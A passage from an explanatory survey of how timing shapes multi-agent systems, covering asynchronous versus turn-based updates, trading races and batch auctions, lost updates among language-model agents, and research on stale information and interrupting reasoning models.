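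El and colleagues call the results similar. For the asynchronous groups, however, they report only how well two mathematical models predict the agents' opinions. The discrete-time model assumes that every agent reconsiders in every step. The continuous-time model allows for agents that don't:

mᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − ε) mᵢ(t) + ε tanh(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ mⱼ(t) + gᵢ)

Here mᵢ is agent i's average opinion, β is the strength of social influence, and ε is the probability that an agent updates at least once in a step. With ε = 1, every agent updates in every step, as in the discrete-time model. At an average of 0.5 updates per step, ε is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.39, so about 61% of agents don't update in a given step.

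The table gives the percentage of opinions each method predicted correctly from the starting opinions alone, for GPT-4o-mini on new questions and new random networks. For both models, it uses the version that gives friendly and unfriendly ties different strengths. The simplest method assumes that nobody changes their mind.

| Question and timing | Nobody changes | Discrete-time model | Continuous-time model |
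|---|---|---|---|
| Political, simultaneous | 71.6 | 76.7 | 80.3 |
| Political, random moments | 76.9 | 62.8 | 78.5 |
| Math, simultaneous | 57.7 | 64.9 | 67.8 |
| Math, random moments | 65.0 | 54.7 | 65.9 |

When agents update at random moments, the continuous-time model beats the discrete-time one by 15.7 points on political statements and 11.2 on math. But it beats the assumption that nobody changes by only 1.6 and 0.9 points, compared with 8.7 and 10.1 points when agents update simultaneously. Its lead over the discrete-time model therefore greatly overstates how well the physics explains the asynchronous groups' behavior.

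Much of this probably comes from the lower update rate. Agents updated eight times in the main experiment but only about four times in the variant, so they had fewer chances to change their minds and "nobody changes" became a better guess. The lower rate also makes the discrete-time model less accurate, because it assumes that everyone reconsiders at every step. Both effects would appear even if the order of updates made no difference. El and colleagues don't report whether oscillators became rarer, and a simple count wouldn't show whether update order mattered, because agents with half as many updates have fewer chances to change sides three times.

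The variant removes simultaneous updates, but its message order makes agents act on old information. When an agent's turn comes, it reads its messages, sends its neighbors its current answer and only then chooses a new one. The neighbors don't receive the new answer until the agent's next turn, on average two steps later. Even two agents that copy each other and strictly alternate can keep changing their answers, because each receives the answer the other held before its latest update.

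El and colleagues also ran only one discussion for each combination of question and network, compared with four in the main experiment. Those four runs often ended differently, even with the same agents, question and network. A cleaner test would keep the average at one update per step, send each new answer immediately, repeat every discussion several times and compare how the groups end up. Until someone runs it, there is little evidence either way on whether language-model groups behave much the same without simultaneous rounds.

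### When the order matters

Laubenbacher, Jarrah and colleagues (2008) explain in *A Mathematical Formalism for Agent-Based Modeling* that when agents take turns, swapping two consecutive agents can change the result only if one responds to the other. AI Metropolis relies on the same principle to let distant residents run several steps apart.

Laubenbacher and colleagues illustrate the linked case with an election between candidates 0 and 1. Voter a is friends with b, c, d and e, whose only friend is a. At first a prefers candidate 1 and the other four prefer candidate 0. Each voter adopts the majority preference among themselves and their friends, choosing candidate 1 if there is a tie.

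If a votes first, a sees four friends who prefer candidate 0 and joins them, and candidate 0 wins 5–0. If b and c vote first, each sees a tie between their own preference and a's, so both choose candidate 1. That puts a in a three-to-two majority, so a stays with candidate 1. Then d and e follow, and candidate 1 wins 5–0. If everyone votes at once, a switches to candidate 0 while the other four switch to candidate 1, which wins 4–1.

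The five voters can vote in 120 different orders, but b, c, d and e don't respond to each other, so the result depends only on which of them vote before a. That leaves 16 cases. Candidate 1 wins whenever at least two of the four vote before a, which happens 60% of the time if the order is random. A simulation that always used the same order would produce the same winner every time.

Links alone don't show how large the effect will be. In *Timing matters*, Radax and Rengs (2010) compared two well-known models that differ in how much their agents interact. They contrasted having every agent act exactly once per step with having each agent act once per step on average. Lawson and Park tested a similar contrast.

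The simpler model was Thomas Schelling's segregation model, in which agents move if too many of their neighbors are a different color. Over 100 runs at each level of tolerance, the two schemes gave almost the same results. One agent's move rarely prevents another from finding a suitable place.

The second was Epstein's demographic prisoner's dilemma, in which agents wander, play against those they meet, reproduce if they do well and die if they do badly. An agent's success depends directly on what other agents do. Radax and Rengs also varied whether each agent completed all its actions before the next one started, or all agents finished moving before anyone played. The schemes gave similar numbers of cooperators and defectors in the easiest setting, but the differences grew as Radax and Rengs reduced the reward for mutual cooperation. At the lowest reward, a change in either aspect of timing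 led to extinction in almost all runs.

With a mutation rate of 50%, the timing mattered less again. Radax and Rengs suggest that this much randomness overwhelmed all other effects. Randomness may also protect simulations of language models, since a model that sometimes answers the same prompt differently is less likely to stay in a perfect swap. But El and colleagues reduced this randomness by taking the majority of five answers, and a designer who wants repeatable results might do the same.

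Timing can matter even for a model that fits real data. Radax and Rengs describe a simulation by Axtell in which agents form companies. The simulation closely matched the sizes and growth rates of US firms when agents acted once per step on average, but the relationship between firm size and growth reversed when each agent acted exactly once per step.

Asynchronous timing does not suit every simulation. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* uses synchronized updates to model populations in which one generation replaces another all at once, and asynchronous updates for populations whose generations overlap. Some software also runs in rounds. El and colleagues give the example of Mixture-of-Agents, in which each language model reads all the answers from the previous round before writing its own. Simultaneous turns describe that system accurately, but they are harder to justify for trading agents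 or personal assistants that different companies run independently, because those agents have no common clock.

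## Races: when the first to act wins

Agents A and B both want a shop's last generator, and they see the listing at the same moment. A takes between 2 and 6 seconds to decide and place an order, B takes between 4 and 8, and all delays within each range are equally likely. The second order to arrive fails. B can win only if both delays fall between 4 and 6 seconds, which happens a quarter of the time, and B is faster in half of those cases. A therefore gets the generator 87.5% of the time.

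A turn-based simulation ignores these delays, so the designer has to settle the matter in some other way:

| How the simulation decides | A's chance of getting the generator |
|---|---|
| Running clock; first order to arrive wins | 87.5% |
| Simultaneous turns; program draws lots | 50% |
| Simultaneous turns; first name on the program's list wins | 100% |
| Sequential turns; B always goes first | 0% |

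Drawing lots here makes B four times as likely to win as it should be. The odds would be right if A and B were equally fast.

The rule also changes whether an agent gains by hurrying. On a running clock, B could raise its chance of winning to 50% by cutting two seconds from its reasoning, at the risk of a worse decision, whereas under turns it would gain nothing.

### Races on stock exchanges

Most large stock exchanges trade continuously, which makes races routine. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Under price-time priority, the offer with the best price trades first, and ties go to the earliest offer. The exchange processes incoming messages one at a time.

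Suppose a market maker, a firm that earns money by keeping offers open to both buyers and sellers, offers 1,000 shares at £10.00 each. Public news then raises their value to £10.03. The market maker sends a cancellation, while other fast traders send orders to buy. If a buy order arrives first, the buyer gains £30 at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping. If nine snipers are each as fast as the market maker, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten.

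Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchange for the race to trade first. An exchange that handles messages one by one has to put somebody first, so a trader can profit even when everyone gets the news at the same instant. In older theories of markets, traders profit by knowing something that others don't. Each firm therefore has a reason to pay for faster equipment, but if they all do, none gains an advantage. Market makers recover their losses from sniping by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors bear the cost.

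Faster trading doesn't eliminate the profit from acting first. Budish and colleagues studied two investments that track the same index of US shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price jumped, the other briefly lagged behind. The median time in which a trader could exploit the gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit per unit barely changed. They estimated that exploiting the gaps in this single pair was worth about $75 million a year.

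Ordinary market data can't show how common races are, because it leaves out failed attempts to trade or cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the complete message traffic of the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, so they could identify the losers as well as the winners.

For the 100 largest companies, the researchers found an average of 537 races a day in each company's shares, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume, or 44% if the researchers allowed a race to last up to 3 milliseconds. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later.

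Each race involves a small sum, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, a figure they extrapolate from one exchange. They also estimate that removing these races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

Six firms won about 82% of these races, so a simulation that picked winners at random from all traders would spread the profits much too widely. In about 4% of races, though, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's and won only because of random delays inside the exchange's computers.

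Language models are too slow to compete for opportunities that last only milliseconds. The fastest model that Pan and colleagues tested took about a quarter of a second to respond, roughly 35 times as long as a 7-millisecond opportunity lasts. Language-model agents are more likely to race each other for things that stay available for seconds or minutes, such as an apartment or a delivery slot.

### Markets that take turns on purpose

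Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treat them as if they had arrived together, in effect giving the market simultaneous turns. It would then carry out every trade at the single price where supply meets demand.

In the example of the outdated offer, the market maker's cancellation might reach the exchange 50 microseconds after the first buy order. That is too late in a continuous market, but in a batch auction both messages usually fall into the same batch, so the market maker is safe. Speed matters only if the news comes in the last 50 microseconds before the batch closes, which is 0.05% of a batch lasting a tenth of a second. Even then, the snipers have to outbid each other for the shares, which pushes the price toward £10.03 and removes most of the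 profit.

The disadvantage of batch auctions is that no new price can form between them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, describes the Taiwan stock exchange's switch from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices became more accurate, while price accuracy changed little for the largest companies. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

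This counts against slow batches more than fast ones. By 2014, Taiwan had shortened its interval from 25 seconds to 5, which is still fifty times as long as a tenth of a second. Experience in Europe is also hard to interpret, because batch auctions there run alongside continuous markets. Aldridge reports that regulators found 99.9% of orders in these auctions tied to prices set elsewhere, so the auctions mostly took their prices from continuous trading.

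Simultaneous turns therefore simulate some real markets accurately. But a real batch auction runs on schedule even if a trader is slow. If auctions were held every tenth of a second, an agent that took 60 seconds to decide would miss 600 of them, whereas a typical turn-based simulation would wait for it.

### When a faster model beats a better one

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much quality a language model can give up for speed. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models generally make better decisions but respond more slowly. The researchers could also speed up a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, which makes it less accurate.

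The trading test HFTBench uses recorded Nvidia and Amazon share prices from a single day. Every agent sees the same prices at one-second intervals. When the gap between the buying and selling price is wide enough, the program prompts the agents for a decision and ranks them by response time. Faster agents get better prices, and this advantage shrinks linearly as the delay grows.

The larger model earned more despite being slower. The 14-billion-parameter model earned 17.2% in the day when it took 1,302 milliseconds to respond, and 26.5% when moderate compression cut this to 713. Further compression reduced the return to 12.9% at 623 milliseconds and to zero at 558. The 7-billion-parameter model responded in 386 to 619 milliseconds, but its decisions were so poor that it lost money at every speed in the main results.

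These figures are weak evidence of the value of speed in a real market. The designers chose how quickly the advantage shrinks, and a slow agent still gets to trade, but at a worse price. The agents' trades don't affect the recorded prices. A return of 26.5% in one day suggests that profits are much easier to make in the test than in real trading.

In the second test, the models fought each other in the video game *Street Fighter*, and a smaller model came out ahead. Kang and colleagues rated the models from their match results, with a higher rating meaning a stronger player:

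| Parameters | Response time (milliseconds) | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 195 | 5.99 |
| 7 billion | 354 | 2.33 |
| 3 billion | 222 | 2.19 |
| 3 billion | 349 | 0.25 |
| 7 billion | 394 | −0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 142 | −1.25 |

The 7-billion-parameter model did better when the two models' response times were nearly equal, at 349 and 354 milliseconds. The 3-billion-parameter model almost matched it at 222 milliseconds and was clearly ahead at 195. In this game, the smaller model therefore had to respond about 1.6 times as fast to make up for its weaker decisions. The smallest model in the table was the fastest but came last.

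The tipping point is approximate. The 7-billion-parameter model lost almost three rating points when it slowed from 354 to 394 milliseconds, so chance or a small difference in speed can change the ratings a lot.

Another comparison shows where extra speed stops helping. The 3-billion-parameter model played against its own uncompressed version at several levels of compression. It won 72.5% of matches at 222 milliseconds per response, 80% at 200, 62.5% at 192 and 12.5% at 178. Each pairing had 40 matches, so the difference between 72.5% and 80% is only three wins, but the drop to 12.5% is too large to be chance. Each action in the game takes a fixed time of about 200 milliseconds, which works like a very short turn. A character can't use responses faster than that, and the compression needed to produce them keeps making its decisions worse.

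### Rankings with and without turns

In *Beyond Scaling*, pairs of models command equal armies on a small map, either in strict turns or in real time. The study tested 14 models in turns and 18 in real time, with nine in both groups. The table ranks these nine against each other by the study's rating, which rewards wins and gives extra credit for quick victories with few losses.

| Model | Rank with turns | Rank in real time |
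|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 8 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 9 | 7 |

The turn-based and real-time rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.07 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse). Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its turn-based matches but only 21% of its real-time ones, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct won 23% with turns and 73% in real time. The opponents differed between the two modes, so the win rates are not strictly comparable.

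The most informative comparisons are between models that differ mainly in whether they reason at length before answering. In turn-based play, Kimi-K2-Thinking rated 371 points above Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, but in real time it rated 73 points below. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B rated 128 points above the other version in turn-based play and 184 points below it in real time.

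Faster models did not always rate higher. In a separate comparison, GLM-4.6 had a higher real-time rating than Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, even though it averaged 178 actions per game and Qwen averaged 492. *Beyond Scaling* attributes GLM-4.6's success partly to the highly optimized servers that ran it. A real-time ranking therefore measures a model together with its hardware, and the same model could drop several places on a busier server.

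It is also unclear how many of these wins came from races. A faster model can act first, but it can also act more often and use fresher information. Neither *Street Fighter* nor the war game separates these advantages. HFTBench separates them better, because every agent makes one decision from the same information each time, but its designers set the reward for arriving early.

### The first offer to arrive

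A race can arise even if no rule favors the first to act. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market built by Microsoft in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. Each agent runs as a separate program, so offers can arrive at different times, and the customer's agent may wait for any number of them before choosing.

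In practice, the agents rarely waited. They chose the first offer 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and seldom chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. *Magentic Marketplace* reports that, overall, agents were 10 to 30 times as likely to choose the first offer as the third. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5.

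The order of search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. A turn-based version of this market might deliver all three offers in one list. If the agents treated that list like the search results, most of the advantage of being first would disappear. Nobody appears to have compared the two versions, but doing so would be a simple way to test whether turn-based timing hides the advantage of acting first.

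*Magentic Marketplace* warns that businesses might invest in faster replies instead of better or cheaper services. The experiments don't establish this, because the businesses in them couldn't learn from earlier sales and so had no chance to start competing on speed. The test of search order used identical businesses, and if the test of offers did too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer. A stronger test would make the third offer clearly cheaper.

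Some indirect evidence suggests that haste leads to worse outcomes. Customers generally did worse when their agents received more search results. With 100 results instead of 3, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. One suggested reason is that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first. But the amount of information may also have confused the agents.

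### Collisions on shared data

Agents can also collide when they are not competing at all. Suppose a shared file records 10 generators in stock. Agent A sells 3 and agent B sells 4, and each has to update the file:

1. A reads 10.
2. B reads 10.
3. A subtracts 3 and writes 7.
4. B subtracts 4 from the 10 it read earlier and writes 6.

The correct number is 3. B has overwritten A's change without noticing, which programmers call a lost update. This is a race condition, a fault that occurs or not depending on the timing of operations. If B had read the file after A's change, it would have read 7 and correctly written 3. Here the last agent to act wins, because its version survives.

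Simultaneous turns don't prevent this. If both agents read 10 at the start of a turn and each submits a new total, one sale is still lost. The designer can avoid the problem by having agents submit changes, such as "subtract 3", instead of totals.

Databases have dealt with lost updates for decades, but a database operation usually takes milliseconds. A language-model agent may take seconds or minutes between reading and writing, which leaves far more time for another agent to change the same data.

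In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to the same piece of shared text with no safeguards, and some work was silently overwritten in all 20 trials. In a separate set of planning tasks, 590 of 639 writes were based on an outdated version of the shared text. When the software checked for changes and rejected outdated writes, none of 638 writes were.

Saving every agent's work can still produce an incoherent result. When several agents wrote to one shared text, the checks preserved every contribution, including those that contradicted each other. A language model acting as judge found contradictions in 100% of these texts, compared with 85.6% when later writes replaced earlier ones, because overwriting removed some disagreements by deleting one side.

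How often collisions happen depends heavily on the task. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, looked for cases where data changed while an agent was generating an answer based on it. For example, an agent might read a travel date of June 14 and book a flight for that day after the user has changed the date to June 21. The rates were 1%, 35% and 100% in three kinds of task. Khan designed the first and last to produce very low and very high rates, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in everyday use.

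Lost updates occur in real software. Khan reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using one of the project's own tests.

### When sequential turns give the same result

Programmers judge whether simultaneous work has gone wrong by checking whether it is serializable, meaning that the result matches what the agents would have produced by working one after another in some order. In the stock example, either order leaves 3 generators, so the result of 6 is not serializable.

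*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case from a live computer cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of some software. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one service, using whatever version that service was running.

1. A lists the services and finds three with the faulty version.
2. At 4.5 seconds, B reads the version of one of them, which is still faulty.
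3. At 6.1 seconds, B creates the trial copy with the faulty version.
4. At 8.2 seconds, A repairs the three services on its list, which doesn't include the new copy.

Both agents reported success, but the copy remained faulty. If A had finished first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had finished first, A would have found the copy and repaired it too. Neither agent overwrote the other's work, and each step made sense at the time, so a more intelligent model might well have made the same mistake.

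Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks that were meant to conflict and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, the agents produced a correct result in only 13% of runs. Two standard remedies from databases fixed most errors but lost nearly all the time saved by working in parallel:

- Locking makes other agents wait while one uses the data. It was 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another, because agents often ended up waiting for each other and one had to start again.
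- Abort-and-retry lets agents work freely but restarts any agent whose information has changed. It was slower than running them one after another, at 0.93 times the speed, and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

Their own method chooses an order in advance but lets the agents work at the same time. When one agent changes something that another has already read, the program notifies the second agent, which corrects only the affected work. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in sequence, with correct results in about 95% of runs. In the remaining runs, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered. Because the order is already fixed, an agent can't move ahead of another by being faster. The method deliberately removes a race from a real-time system, as a batch auction does.

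If a real system is serializable, a simulation with sequential turns can reproduce its final state, provided that each turn covers a whole task. If each turn covers only one step, the agents' tasks can still interleave. In the cluster example, A could list the services on its first turn, B could create the faulty copy on the next two, and A could then repair the services on its original list, leaving the copy faulty.

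Simultaneous turns can even create results that no sequence would, such as the endless swapping between the two agents who copy each other's opinions.

Serializability also doesn't determine who wins a race. In the generator example, either A or B can buy the generator first and leave the other to find it gone. Both results are serializable because each matches a sequence of turns, but A's speed makes it seven times as likely to win. A designer who had measured the agents' delays could let A go first in 87.5% of runs and get the right odds without a running clock. This works for a single purchase, but if A can buy, resell and buy again before B finishes its first decision, the designer also needs to know how many turns A gets.

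## Old information and interruption: when the world moves while an agent thinks

A slow decision can go wrong even when no other agent is competing to act first. Suppose agent A reads that a bridge is open and spends 60 seconds planning a delivery route across it, but the bridge closes after 20 seconds. If A doesn't find out until it has decided, it sends the truck toward a closed bridge, acting on a stale observation. If the news arrives while A is still thinking, that is an interruption, and A can avoid the mistake only if it can stop and change its plan. Neither situation arises if the simulation pauses the clock while A thinks, because the bridge stays open until A has decided.

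An observation is more likely to go stale when the world changes faster or the agent thinks longer. If relevant changes arrive at random, averaging λ per minute, the chance of at least one during a decision of T minutes is 1 − e^(−λT). With one change every ten minutes on average, the chance is about 10% for a 60-second decision and 0.2% for a one-second decision.

### The same bombs with the clock running and paused

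*GPTNT*, the bomb-defusal benchmark from June 2026, offers the cleanest comparison of turn-based and asynchronous timing with more than one agent. One model, the Defuser, sees the bomb and can operate it. The other, the Expert, has the manual but can't see the bomb. They communicate only by text, and they lose if they make three mistakes or the countdown ends.

The two models act without waiting for each other when the clock is running, but take turns when it is paused, with each of the Defuser's turns taking three seconds off the countdown. Five models each played with a copy of themselves and attempted 110 single-puzzle bombs once each, ten for each of eleven puzzle types.

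| Model | Defused with the clock running | Defused with the clock paused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| Average | 9.5% | 24.4% |

Pausing the clock changed the best model from Gemini 3 Flash to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini led Sonnet by only two bombs on the running clock, which could easily be chance. Sonnet led by 20 when the clock was paused, and that 22-bomb change in the gap is more convincing.

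The password puzzle shows how the running clock made Sonnet lose. The Defuser has to click through letters until they spell a valid word. Sonnet solved all ten of these puzzles with the clock paused, needing 44.3 clicks on average. With the clock running, it averaged 34.1 clicks within the time limit and solved only two.

Bombs with three or four puzzles were too hard for the models under either condition. Out of ten such bombs, no model defused any with the clock running, and only Sonnet and GPT-5.2 defused any with it paused, one each. Pairs of human players, who talked aloud and played with the clock running, defused 2.8 on average.

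Pausing the clock shifted the models' failures on these bombs from timeouts toward mistakes. Making three mistakes caused 34% of the failures on the running clock and half of those on the paused clock. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 10% to 67%. This is probably because pairs that would have run out of time had longer to make a third mistake, not because the paused clock made the models more careless.

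The size of the effect is uncertain, because the test used only ten bombs per type of puzzle and developers have released newer models since. The paused mode also makes the models alternate and counts every turn as three seconds, so the two modes differ in more than whether the clock pauses. The researchers effectively turned off extended reasoning and capped each response at 1,000 tokens. In early trials, models had routinely used more than 4,000 reasoning tokens per turn, which took about a minute. Reasoning that long would add no time on a paused clock, so the comparison may understate how much pausing helps models that reason at length.

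*GPTNT* also measures lost time more than stale information, because most of the bomb stays the same while the models write. One exception is a button that the Defuser must release when the timer shows a certain digit, so a late response fails even if its reasoning was correct. There is almost no interruption, because a message reaches a model only when that model begins its next response. If the Expert notices an error and sends a correction, a Defuser that is already writing will still cut the wrong wire.

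### A fast and a slow process together

Information goes stale much faster in the three games that Wen and colleagues built:

- In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of moving cars.
- In Snake, it steers a growing snake toward apples that soon disappear.
- In Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner who follows a script.

The researchers compared three designs on their token clock. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers within each step without reasoning at length. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which may reason for several steps before producing a series of moves. AgileThinker runs both models at once. Its planner reasons continuously. Toward the end of each step, its fast process reads the current game state and the planner's unfinished reasoning, then picks a move.

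Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were averaged over the games. At 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, whereas AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In games of medium difficulty, cutting the step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 lowered the planning agent's score from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. Combining the two processes therefore helped a lot when time was short, but not when there was plenty of it.

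One game of Snake shows why the combination works. The planning agent worked out its moves from the snake's position at the first step. The snake had moved by the time the agent finished, and the outdated moves led the snake into a wall. The same reasoning included a warning that eating the nearest apple would trap the snake a few steps later. General advice like this goes out of date more slowly than exact instructions, so the warning was still true and AgileThinker's fast process could apply it to the snake's current position.

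Cutting off the slow model, R1, at a token limit did not work. It scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, mostly because it had not yet chosen a move.

They also checked the results in real time, with one step every six minutes:

| Design | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning agent | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

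Six minutes per move is extremely slow for a video game, but R1 needed about that long to write 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker runs two models at the same time, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computing.

### Training in a world that doesn't wait

AgileThinker relies on models that learned to reason while nothing around them changed. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, in Snake and Frogger games that kept moving while it reasoned. In the tests, the games advanced every 50 to 400 tokens, much faster than in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

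The training had three parts. First, the model practiced on a running clock. Second, the program inserted each new state of the game into the model's reasoning as soon as it occurred, instead of waiting for the model to act. Third, the games started at a slow 1,600 tokens per step and gradually sped up. The table shows the scores in Snake as the researchers added each part.

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
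|---|---|---|---|
| Paused clock | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Running clock | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Running clock, new states inserted during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a gradual increase in speed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The difference between the second and third rows is the closest measure of the effect of stale observations alone. Fresh information raised the score by 38 points at 200 tokens per step but by only 3 to 5 points at the faster speeds, so it seems to help much only when the agent has time to use it. On a version of Snake that the model had not practiced, the gain at 200 tokens per step was 10 points.

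Schneider and colleagues also counted how games of Frogger ended. At 50 tokens per step, the model trained with the clock paused lost every game because a car hit the frog while the model was still thinking. A model that had to act within every step never lost this way, but it made a fatal move in 76% of games. The model with the full training lost 19% of games through delay and 12% through bad moves, and won 69%.

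Across both games, the model with the full training earned on average 33% more reward than the best method without real-time training, and 55% more on unfamiliar tasks. AgileThinker did poorly here, possibly because the games left it so little time or because a small model is a weaker planner. The results come from one small model that played simple games alone. The training also relies on gradually speeding up the world, which is possible only in a simulation.

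### What models do with news that arrives mid-thought

Models without such training often handle new information badly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested three openly available models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small, by interrupting them while they solved math and programming problems. The researchers recorded each model's complete reasoning, cut it off at a chosen point between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted an interruption and let the model continue.

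When models were ordered to answer immediately, they were more accurate the later the order came. But models interrupted early often kept reasoning in the answer, which could make it up to ten times as long. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage". Interrupting an agent that does this doesn't make it finish sooner.

A request to hurry usually shortened the output. On harder problems, though, some models "panicked", dropping their reasoning at once and giving a wrong answer. When the request came 30% of the way through, panic accounted for more than 90% of the new errors.

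The third kind of interruption changed the problem, for example by giving a variable a new value, so the model needed the update to get the right answer. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. About 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% point came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model fails to check the new information and work it into its reasoning. Adding a short instruction on how to treat the update fixed this on the easier math tests and reduced it on the harder tests.

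Even if a simulation delivers news to an agent while it is thinking, the agent can therefore still act as if it had only the old information.

Wu and colleagues could not run the same tests on closed models because the companies' interfaces didn't let users interrupt the models' reasoning or add information to it. According to *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, some coding assistants now accept new instructions while they work, but their developers have not disclosed exactly how. If a service doesn't accept input during a request, a simulation can only add new information by cancelling the request and starting again, and the agent loses the thinking it has already done.

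### How to make an agent interruptible

In 2024, Ginart and colleagues presented an early way to handle interruptions in a voice assistant, which is always either idle, listening, generating a response or speaking. Each event enters a queue with a priority number, and lower numbers are more urgent. If the user starts to talk, the assistant stops speaking immediately. A tool result has a default priority of 1, which is urgent enough to interrupt the assistant while it is generating a response but not while it is speaking. In their example of a travel assistant, a finished itinerary would therefore wait until the assistant had finished talking about the weather.

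Interruption can also make the assistant's record of the conversation wrong. The assistant generates text faster than it can speak, so a user may cut it off before hearing everything it wrote. The program then keeps only the words the assistant spoke, so that the model doesn't go on as if the user had heard the rest. Ginart and colleagues offer sample recordings but no measurements of how well the design works.

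*Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* (Gim, Lee and Zhong, 2024) describes a system that inserts new information into the text a model is generating. Suppose a user asks an agent to find nearby florists and text them a question about prices. The model starts the search and writes the message while the search runs. When the results are ready, the system adds them, with a marker, to the end of the text so far, and the model continues from there. If the model is writing a command, the system holds the results back, because inserting them there would garble the command. A model with nothing left to do can pause until the next result arrives.

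Tasks finished 1.6 to 5.4 times as fast as when the model waited for each tool in turn, and up to 2.1 times as fast as when it started several tools together and waited for all of them. But these interruptions are easy to handle because they deliver expected results from tools the model called. A closed bridge is harder to handle because it makes the plan itself wrong.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, from September 2026, presents the most general design. Several routines of the same model run at once and can read each other's memory directly. A slow routine might reason about strategy while a fast one chooses actions, and the fast one can use the slow one's unfinished reasoning without reading it as text. New information enters the shared memory while both continue. In two scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*, this agent reacted much faster than a version that reasoned before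 every move, and it kept the benefit of reasoning.

Another test used 34 tasks in which an agent watches the logs of a running computer system for faults such as memory leaks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B identified the fault in 21 tasks when it read each log to the end before answering. With concurrent routines, it identified 19 but answered after seeing 55% of the log on average. The concurrent routines worked only when the model was instructed to ignore unrelated problems. Without that instruction, it received updates on time but spent so long on irrelevant details that it fell behind the log, and its accuracy dropped below 10%.

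The paper warns that when routines run concurrently, a fast one may take a harmful action before a slower one that checks for mistakes can intervene. An order to stop is more reliable if the program enforces it without consulting the model, as an exchange does when it halts trading.

### When to speak and when to look again

Without turns, an agent also has to decide when to act. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025), an earlier design in which a model thinks and replies at the same time, lets the model decide. The program regularly inserts a question about whether the private thoughts are still ahead of the public reply and compares the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". If "no" is at least as likely as "yes", the reply pauses until the thinking has caught up.

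In a group chat, the agent also has to consider what other people are doing. *Time to Talk* studied this in Mafia, a game in which a few players are secretly mafia members and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. Talking too much or too little can look suspicious, and the group voted out the most talkative players disproportionately often.

The agent in the study uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, both as the scheduler that decides when to speak and as the generator that writes the messages. The program delays each message by one second per word to imitate typing. With n active players, the scheduler's instructions encourage the agent to talk if it has sent less than 1/n of the messages and to listen if it has sent more.

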